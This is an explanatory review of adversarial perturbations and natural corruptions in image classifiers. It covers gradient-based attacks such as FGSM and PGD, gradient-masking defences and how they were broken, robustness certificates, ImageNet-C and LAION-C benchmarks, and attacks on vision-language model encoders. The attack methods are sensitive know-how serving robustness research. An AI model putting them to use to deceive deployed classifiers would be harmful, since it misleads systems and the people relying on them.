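# Adversarial and natural noise as sources of distrust in deep neural networks

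## Classifiers, two kinds of noise, and what a certificate is

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object it shows, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the network's numerical weights from labelled examples, so engineers do not write its rules by hand. Such networks classify most images in standard tests correctly, but a small change to an image can make them fail. The change is called an adversarial perturbation if someone computed it to cause an error, and natural noise or natural corruption if fog, blur, file compression or a poor sensor produced it. Both kinds of failure affect warranted trust, which is reliance justified by a system's actual ability. One response is certified robustness, a proof or statistical guarantee that a network keeps its prediction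 or its accuracy under a stated set of changes.

The usual example of adversarial noise is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave it to GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They then shifted the image's pixel values up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot see the difference, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records. Photographing the same panda through fog might also lead the network to give a wrong label, with no attacker involved. A person would see the fog and still recognise the animal. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) compares misclassified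 clear images, adversarial images and images with added fog.

### From pixels to a label

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. Each small colour picture in the CIFAR-10 benchmark is 3,072 numbers. Every unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and, in the most common design, replaces a negative result with zero. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, work through a toy network with two inputs. If the inputs are 0 and 1, a unit with weights 4 and 1 computes 4×0 + 1×1 = 1 and passes on 1. A unit with weights 0 and −2 computes −2 and passes on 0. This process repeats layer by layer until the last layer, which gives one score for each class. The label is the class with the largest score.

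The scores change gradually as the image changes, but the label changes abruptly. If "panda" scores 7.0 and "gibbon" 6.5, the label stays "panda" until some change to the image closes the 0.5 gap, and then it switches to "gibbon".

Test accuracy is the share of correct labels on images that the training procedure never used. It estimates the probability that the network correctly labels an image drawn at random from the same source. This estimate is very good with 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 95%, since random sampling typically shifts it by only about 0.2 percentage points.

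Test images and the images a classifier later receives may not come from the same source. Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, can be treated as an unbiased sample only of the handwriting of American employees and high school students. Accuracy on MNIST carries over to other writers only if their digits resemble those in the set. It is also hard to check whether two sets of images come from the same source. *ShiftGuard* (2026) guarantees a limit on the error rate among images that a classifier accepts, but only for clean images from the same source as its calibration data. Although its calibration and evaluation images both come from CIFAR-10, the paper concedes that its experiments cannot verify that the two follow one distribution, since accuracy can shift on a nominally identical new test set.

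*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a classifier can have excellent test accuracy even if tiny perturbations change its predictions. Test accuracy weights each error by how often the data source produces that input, so it is barely lowered by errors on inputs that are very close to ordinary images but almost never occur by chance. Test accuracy can also miss errors caused by fog, because the test set may contain hardly any foggy images.

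### Who or what selects the change

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that "robust" means little until one names both the performance that should stay stable and the changes it should withstand. They describe adversarial perturbations as "non-random and precisely constructed", and natural ones as arising spontaneously where the system operates. An optimiser (a search procedure) looks through the allowed changes for the adversarial perturbation that harms the network most, whereas the environment supplies a sample of natural noise regardless of whether it harms that particular network.

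The appearance of a change is a poor guide to whether it is natural or adversarial noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) includes fog among 15 corruptions for testing classifiers, and generates it with the diamond-square algorithm, which gives every image its own random cloud. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses the same algorithm but lets an optimiser set its parameters. The result still looks like fog. The randomly drawn versions of the paper's distortions had minimal effect on classifiers, but the optimised versions caused errors that the networks made with high confidence. With snow, the optimiser made the flakes fainter but placed them so that they exposed more errors than a heavy random snowfall.

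Adversarial noise does not require malice. An engineer who runs the optimiser on the company's own network to find its weak points gets the same perturbation as an attacker would. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, keeps the word "attack" for convenience but notes that nothing in its mathematics requires intent.

The common phrase "adversarial noise" is misleading because the perturbation is not random. The perturbation of the panda looks like static when printed as a picture, but the same method applied to the same image and network produces the same pattern again. Random static raises a class score through some pixels and lowers it through others, so the effects largely cancel. In the adversarial pattern, the sign at each pixel is set so that the effects add up. Brau and colleagues note that such perturbations take little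 computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

### The size of a change

There are two standard ways to measure the size of a change to an image. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel.

If the three grey pixels of an image change in brightness from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90 to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.90, the changes are +0.03, −0.04 and 0. The ℓ2 size of this change is √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05, and the ℓ∞ size is 0.04. If all three pixels had changed by 0.04, the ℓ∞ size would still be 0.04, but the ℓ2 size would be about 0.07. The gap widens as more pixels change. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.04 gives an ℓ2 size of about 2.2, while the ℓ∞ size is still 0.04. A radius can therefore be interpreted only when its measure and the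 scale of the pixel values are known.

Neither measure was designed for changes in weather or lighting. A uniform colour shift changes every pixel, so its ℓ2 size is very large, even though a person can still easily recognise what the picture shows. Certificates against natural changes therefore often use a different measure, such as how much the image is brightened.

### Two measures of robustness

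*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines both kinds of robustness using the error set E, the set of inputs that the network misclassifies. Both definitions assume that changing the input does not change its correct label, so the correct label for a panda in fog is still "panda".

Corruption robustness is the probability that a noisy input lies outside the error set:

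P[x ∉ E], where x is drawn from a stated distribution of noisy images.

Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input has no error within distance ε of it:

P[d(x, E) > ε] is the probability that x, drawn at random from the clean images, is more than ε away from E, where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest point of E.

An image that the network already misclassifies is at distance zero from the error set, so it counts against adversarial robustness at every ε. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average-case and adversarial robustness as worst-case. Corruption robustness depends on the probability that noise puts an image in the error set, while adversarial robustness depends on the distance from the image to that set.

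A network can nearly always withstand very large random changes to an image and still fail under a tiny, deliberately chosen one. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise, meaning independent random values from a bell curve, to every pixel of a panda photograph. A typical noisy copy lay at an ℓ2 distance of 31.4 from the original, and the network labelled only 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". When they searched for an error, they found one at distance 0.189, about 166 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A less restricted search, which accepted any wrong label, found one at 0.024.

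### What a certificate guarantees

In industries such as aviation, "certification" means approval by an authority, and Huang and colleagues also use the word this way. In the robustness literature, however, a certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated confidence, that a property holds over a whole perturbation set, the set of changed inputs under consideration. There are three main kinds of certificate, which differ in the property they cover.

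The most familiar kind of certificate proves that the label of a given image stays the same under every allowed change up to some size, called the certified radius. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of these methods, describe the task as finding the smallest lead that the true class can have over any other class anywhere in the perturbation set, and checking that it is above zero. The lead does not have to be calculated exactly. If "panda" leads by 3 points, and a method proves that no allowed change can cut its lead over any class by more than 2, the label is safe. Some methods attach a confidence, such as 99.9%, to the result. One is randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The confidence accounts for randomness in the method's own sampling, and the guarantee still covers every change within the radius, as Zhao (2025) points out in *Probabilistic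 Robustness in Deep Learning*.

Such a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if the network confidently mistakes the panda for a gibbon, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on nearby images. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly and certified at a given radius.

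A weaker property is that one prediction rarely fails. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argued for it using the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network is unlikely to be perfect, so some failure will almost always exist, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. They proposed estimating the probability of failure when changes come from a stated distribution, and comparing it with an acceptable level of risk. This is called probabilistic robustness. The resulting guarantee holds only for the stated distribution. If the poodle labels were the only errors in Ford and colleagues' noisy pandas, a guarantee of "less than 1% failures under this noise" would be true, but it would give no protection against someone who looks for the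 error at distance 0.189.

The remaining kind concerns average accuracy over a population of images. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove lower bounds of the form

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before it − ψ(ε),

where ε limits the average size of the change across the population and ψ is a known function that grows with ε. (The bound applies to a version of the network that randomly alters each input before classifying it.) Because only the average is limited, some images may change a great deal and others not at all, which suits weather better than a fixed limit per image. The shift may be natural or adversarial. But a guaranteed accuracy of 70% permits 30 errors in every 100 images and does not identify them, which is little comfort to a user who depends on one particular prediction.

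*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) shows how to use sampling to turn guarantees about single inputs into one about a population. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn examples each have a certificate that the model succeeds on at least 99% of random perturbations. A standard inequality subtracts about 4.3 percentage points from the 90% to account for sampling error, at 95% confidence. Multiplying the result by 0.99 gives a guaranteed success rate of roughly 85% on new examples. Like ordinary test accuracy, this guarantee assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the sample.

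### Finding no failure is not a certificate

The usual way to test adversarial robustness is to attack the network and count how often the attacks fail. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled, but a failed one shows only that this search found no adversarial example in the time it had. By Mu and Lim's count, even a small MNIST image has more than 10^200 neighbours, so no search can try them all. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had withstood every earlier attack.

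Attacks thus give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose that an attack defeats the network on 400 of 1,000 test images, including those it misclassifies without an attack, and that a certification method certifies 450 others, all correctly classified. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 45% and 60%. Neither the failed attack nor the missing certificate settles the remaining 150 images, since a stronger attack might defeat the network on some of them and a sharper proof might certify others.

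Random testing is a partial exception, because it can give a probabilistic guarantee. If an engineer draws 10,000 independent noisy copies of an image from a stated distribution and the network classifies all of them correctly, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure probability under that noise is below about 0.03%. But no number of copies can guarantee correct classification under every allowed change, because a finite sample can miss errors that are rare enough under the distribution, and an optimiser may still find them.

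## How chosen perturbations change a network's prediction

An attacker finds an adversarial perturbation with the same calculation that engineers use to train the network. Both use the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high score and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight or pixel value increased slightly. Engineers use it to change the weights and lower the loss on a fixed set of images, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, so the search takes little computation.

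### Searching with the gradient

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported the problem in deep networks, set up the search as constrained optimisation. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the task is to find the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 size for which the network labels x + r as l, while every pixel stays in the valid range from 0 to 1. An exact solution is hard to compute. The paper instead minimised a weighted sum,

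c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

and searched for a weight c at which the label switched. The first term keeps the change small, and the second pulls the network towards the wrong label.

This is a targeted attack, because it aims at one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, and Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, write both as one problem with different sets of acceptable labels. A common alternative is to fix the largest allowed change, ε, and look for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most:

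maximise loss(x + δ, y), where y is the correct label and no pixel changes by more than ε.

The simplest way to do this takes a single step. In the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, every pixel moves by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

This step produced the panda perturbation. On MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.25, the same step raised one network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in these wrong answers was 97.6%.

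Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version for CIFAR-10, where ε is 8/255, or eight brightness steps of an 8-bit image file. The attack starts from a random allowed perturbation, computes the gradient there, and moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. It then projects the result back into the allowed set. For example, if a step takes a pixel's change from +7/255 to +9/255, the projection returns it to +8/255. The attack typically repeats this cycle 10 to 40 times. It recomputes the gradient each time because the gradient describes the network only close to the current image. After a step, some units that had output zero start to output positive values, and the best direction changes.

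### Why many small changes add up

A linear model shows why such small changes work. Suppose that the score for "panda" minus the score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a picture the size of those in CIFAR-10, and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who may change each number by up to 8/255, about 0.031, can reduce panda's lead the most by lowering the numbers with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change reduces the lead by only 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together reduce it by about 0.96. If "panda" was ahead by 0.5, "gibbon" is now ahead by 0.46, and the model changes its label.

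Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down. The changes are as large as before but mostly cancel. Their total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. Closing a lead of 0.5 by chance would take a deviation almost 29 times that large, which practically never happens.

The aligned changes are about 55 times as effective as a typical random set. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, 3,072, so it grows as inputs are added. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, which gives a ratio of 388.

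Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, but they pointed out that designers deliberately choose nearly linear units because these are easier to train. They also showed that a purely linear classifier has the same weakness. Its error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under the one-step attack. The attack's success on deep networks is further evidence, because its formula is exact only for a linear model. But the linear account is only approximate. Extra steps would add nothing if a network were linear over the whole allowed set, and in practice they make attacks considerably stronger.

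The argument also does not imply that every accurate network must be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle hold its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels, though ordinary training does not require it to.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, engineers attack the training images and teach the network to label the attacked versions correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean images and images altered by the one-step attack. Their MNIST network's error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by the same amount left the error rate at 86.2%. The random changes mostly cancelled out, as in the linear example, and gave the network little to learn from.

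Multi-step attacks then defeated networks that had trained against a single step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put the goal in a general form:

minimise, over the weights, the average over training images of [the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause].

Training alternates between the two parts. An attack first searches for the worst perturbation of each image under the current weights. The engineers then update the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training images. The worst perturbation shifts whenever the weights change, so the paper justifies this update with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. For smooth functions, the theorem implies that the update can ignore the shift and still reduce the worst-case loss, if the attack has found the true worst perturbation. Real attacks find only an approximation,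 but in the paper's experiments the loss under attack fell consistently during training.

The price is time and clean accuracy. By Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, a ten-step attack makes each training step nine times as expensive. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, measured the effect on accuracy with ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, by running a multi-step attack on CIFAR-10 test images:

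| Largest change to any pixel | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |

The ordinary network misclassifies almost every image once each pixel can change by two brightness steps. Adversarial training makes accuracy fall much more slowly as perturbations grow, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by ten points, and the network still misclassifies half the images at 8/255, the perturbation size used in training. At 16/255 its accuracy is 12%.

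### Defences that hid the gradient

Researchers have proposed many other defences, which often need less computation. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that most defences either train the network on adversarial images, use a second classifier to detect and reject them, or try to remove the perturbation before classifying the image. They count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, and researchers typically break eight or more in one paper.

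An early case was defensive distillation, which trains one network on the class probabilities that another produces. Existing attacks failed against it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) examined why, built stronger attacks, and concluded that distillation "provides only limited value".

The defence had often made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image. But changes that push enough pixels over a rounding threshold can still switch the label. An attacker can find such changes by leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient and restoring it when testing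 the result.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference of that year and found that seven relied on this effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three causes. Some defences, like the rounding example, include an operation with no usable gradient. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs between runs. Defences that run an image through a network many times in a row can make the gradient shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

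Diffusion purification does several of these things together. It adds random noise to the image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise over dozens of steps, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation too. *DiffAttack* (2023) explains that AutoAttack, then the strongest standard attack, failed against such defences because of unstable gradients, randomness and the memory needed to trace so many steps. *ADBM* (2024) re-tested DiffPure, a well-known version, with a more complete gradient calculation. Only 42% to 49% of CIFAR-10 images were still classified correctly at 8/255, no better than with the small adversarially trained network above.

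Surviving known attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since a misleading gradient can make an attack fail even when the network misclassifies nearby inputs. A defence's designers usually choose the attacks for its first evaluation, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and build an attack to fit it. Researchers have listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases, so a defence that passes it may still have a hidden gradient.

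In March 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 21% of the real defence implementations in their benchmark without human help. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so they can probably break more now.

### The best measured robustness

Researchers responded to the inflated results by agreeing on a common test, AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for a defence's designers to adjust. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the attacks as two versions of projected gradient descent, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and the Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so still works when a defence hides them. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended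 models and found lower accuracy in all but one, often by over ten percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. When Bunzel (2026) reviewed it for *VanillaBench* in July 2026, the top model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Even the best listed model thus misclassifies about a quarter of the test images when an attacker can make barely visible changes. The best robust accuracy was 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the allowed change was only 4/255. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

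The top robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, about thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary classifier. Some of this gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks of the same design, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the benchmark.

The record may be slightly too high. It was set with MeanSparse, a method from Amini and colleagues that takes an adversarially trained network and replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This flattens the network's response much as rounding does, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks the gradient. They built an attack that takes the method into account, but describe testing it only on ResNet-18. The attack lowered robust accuracy from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above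 the 51.6% of the same network without MeanSparse, so the gain looks real on this small network. Even if MeanSparse added nothing to the large network, the record would fall only to the 73.71% which that network achieved without it.

AutoAttack also raises a more general doubt because it is only a set of known attacks. Talluri reports that a later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Talluri also describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the worst kind for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. A score of 75% at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 is therefore weak evidence of robustness to other perturbation sets.

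More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic images. From the trend, they predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. In a small study, people shown attacked images were also right only about 90% of the time. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. If this estimate is right, the fair target at 8/255 is 90%, and networks are closer to human performance than their leaderboard scores suggest.

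### Vision-language models

The same attacks work on models that answer questions about images. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, which a language model processes together with the text. The encoder is a neural network that takes pixels as input, so an attacker can follow its gradient as before. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks the encoder alone, without computing gradients through the much larger language model. The attack therefore takes less computation, and the attacker needs only the encoder's weights.

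Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that the performance of unprotected models fell to nearly zero under attack. Encoders adversarially trained on large image-text datasets made the whole system much more robust. Randomly transforming the image before passing it to an unprotected model helped about as much. The last result deserves some caution, because randomness also makes gradients noisy, and the measured benefit depends on how thoroughly the attack averages over the transformations.

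Models that are available only as a commercial service are harder to test this way. *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap in Adversarial Defenses Against Vision-Language Model-Based Plagiarism* (2026) altered images of exam questions about electronic circuits and logic, to see whether teachers could stop students from having a model answer them. The changes reduced the performance of the smaller models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, proportionally more than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one set of questions, Gemini's accuracy by majority vote over repeated runs rose from 90% to 100%, but a stricter measure of its consistency across runs fell from 90% to 70%. The alterations had made its answers less stable, which the accuracy figure alone would not have shown.

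### Transfer and physical objects

An attacker without access to a network's weights can compute a perturbation on a different network and try it on the target. Huang and colleagues report that the 2013 work found such transfer between networks with different designs and training data. Goodfellow and colleagues measured it between their two MNIST networks. Images made to fool the adversarially trained network also fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, while the rate in the other direction was 19.6%.

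That second figure is slightly higher than the 17.9% error rate from the one-step attack using the trained network's own gradient. A good search using that gradient should cause at least as many errors as images made to fool another network, which suggests that the one-step attack missed some errors. Multi-step attacks later confirmed this.

The linear example helps to explain transfer. Networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. Suppose two networks' weights have the same sign for only 60% of the inputs. A perturbation computed for the first network then pushes the second in the wrong direction at 60% of the inputs and the right direction at 40%. The net effect is a fifth of 0.96, or 0.19, which is still 11 times the effect of a typical random perturbation. Keeping a network's weights secret is therefore only a partial defence. The Square Attack does not need the weights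 either, since it works from the network's outputs.

All the accuracies above come from digital images, where the attacker sets each pixel exactly. In a physical attack, the attacker alters an object, such as a sign, but does not control the distance or angle from which a camera photographs it. The panda perturbation, at one brightness step per pixel, would probably be lost. A physical perturbation has to keep working as the view and lighting change, and has to survive the blur, glare and sensor noise that already cause errors. It need not be faint, since people may ignore a visible mark, so limits such as 8/255 fit physical attacks badly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that adversarial examples could compromise real systems, and that guarantees based on pixel distances are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of the image. Robust accuracy on a leaderboard cannot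 be converted into a success rate for attacks on objects, and whether real attackers would choose such methods is a separate question.

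## How weather, blur and sensor noise degrade predictions

Natural noise can enter an image at every step between the scene and the network, starting with light and weather. Fog replaces part of the light from an object with its own. If fog with a brightness of 0.8 replaces half the light, neighbouring pixels at 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.5 and 0.7, which halves the contrast between them. Snow hides parts of the object, frost covers the lens or window, and changes in daylight alter the brightness of the whole image.

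An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of the scene over a small disc, and a moving camera smears it along a line. Both kinds of blur mix neighbouring pixels, which removes fine texture but mostly preserves large shapes.

Light then reaches the sensor as separate photons, and the number counted varies randomly by about its square root, which is called shot noise. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 photons at dusk varies by about 10, or 10%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also link Gaussian noise to low light, and isolated wrong pixels to bit errors. Finally, the camera usually saves the picture as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail to save space and leaves small artefacts.

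### Software between the file and the network

Even a perfect photograph can change before it reaches the network. Engineers often train a network with one set of software tools and run it with another, for instance on a specialised chip. *SysNoise* (2023) measured how much these mismatches degrade predictions. JPEG decoders use different approximations of the same formula, so one file can produce slightly different pixel values. Resizing methods differ more. Suppose a program shrinks a row of four pixels to two, and the original values are 0, 100, 0 and 100. A method that keeps every second pixel gives either two 0s or two 100s, while one that averages neighbours gives two 50s.

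The study trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, on images that the Pillow software library had resized with bilinear interpolation, which averages nearby pixels. The network classified 76.6% of ImageNet test images correctly when they were resized the same way. Accuracy fell to 72.2% when Pillow copied the nearest pixel instead, and to 75.3% when another library did the bilinear interpolation.

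Other mismatches alter the network's arithmetic and leave its input unchanged. For example, some chips round the weights to 8-bit integers. This rounding alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by 1.09 points when added to the other mismatches. All the mismatches together lowered accuracy by 3.95 points for ResNet-50 and 9.97 points for a tiny network for microcontrollers. Unlike fog, this kind of noise affects every image the deployed system processes, so engineers can measure its effect before release by running the test set through the final software.

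### Inside the network

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how noise in an image changes the features across the layers of ResNet-18, where a feature is the output of one channel. They divided the change in each feature by the change in the image. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, many features in early layers were stable, but the proportion of stable features fell in deeper layers. They then switched off half of the first layer's features and retrained only the final classification step on clean images. Networks that kept the stable half lost less accuracy under noise than networks that kept the unstable half. This suggests that instability in the first layer contributes to misclassification.

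Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, mapped which regions of an image contribute most to a class score. In their examples, these regions lay over the object in clean images, but noise shifted them elsewhere or broke them up.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The standard benchmark for natural noise is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by altering ImageNet's validation images with software. It has 15 types of corruption:

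- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, and researchers also use it to test certified networks. The rules discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions, because it is meant to measure how well a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on.

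Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. For each corruption type c,

corruption error for c = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities).

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 38%, 48%, 60% and 74%, which sum to 250%, and AlexNet's sum to 400%. The network's corruption error for fog is 250 ÷ 400, or 62.5%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over all 15 corruption types. An mCE of 62.5% therefore means that the network's error is, on average across the types, 62.5% of AlexNet's, not that the network misclassifies 62.5% of the images.

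A network can improve its mCE just by making fewer errors on clean images. A second measure, the relative mCE, corrects for this by first subtracting each network's clean error rate from its error rate at each severity. If the clean error rates in the example are 24% for the network and 44% for AlexNet, the relative error for fog is (250 − 120) ÷ (400 − 220), or 72%.

In 2019, correcting for error on clean images removed most of the apparent progress. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%, against AlexNet's baseline of 100%, but its relative mCE was 105%. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more. Some larger networks did better, such as ResNeXt-101, with a relative mCE of about 80%. Even very gentle changes could alter predictions. When a photograph's scale changed gradually over a series of frames, ResNet-18's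 label changed between 15.6% of neighbouring frame pairs.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the benchmark leaves out some common changes, such as rotating, shifting or partly covering an object. Its averages also hide large differences between images. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) show a photograph of a bird that a network labelled correctly until it was rotated. The network then labelled it "airplane", "cat" or "dog", depending on the angle, yet it correctly labelled every rotated copy of another bird photograph. They used this difference to build a tool that warns users about fragile inputs. It makes random variants of an incoming image and flags the image if the network's labels for them vary too much.

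### LAION-C

Today's largest vision models learn from images collected across the web, which include many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen similar noise before. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a widely used web collection, and easily found images that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. They then built a benchmark from six distortions that are so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

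- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
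- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", which gives about 131,000 test images. By a standard measure of how much two image collections differ, LAION-C is about 70 units from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 units from it.

To test whether low accuracy on such images meant that the distortions had destroyed the objects, Li and colleagues trained one large model on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Most of the images therefore still contain enough information for a correct answer, though the trained model may have found cues that people would not use.

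The study tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose AI models that accept images (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 19 people. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Together they completed 11,400 trials. The best vision model, EVA-G, classified 67.5% of the images correctly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The best person scored 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but these two scores are out of date because much stronger general-purpose models have appeared since then.

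The models' lead came from three of the distortions:

| Distortion | Best listed vision model | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

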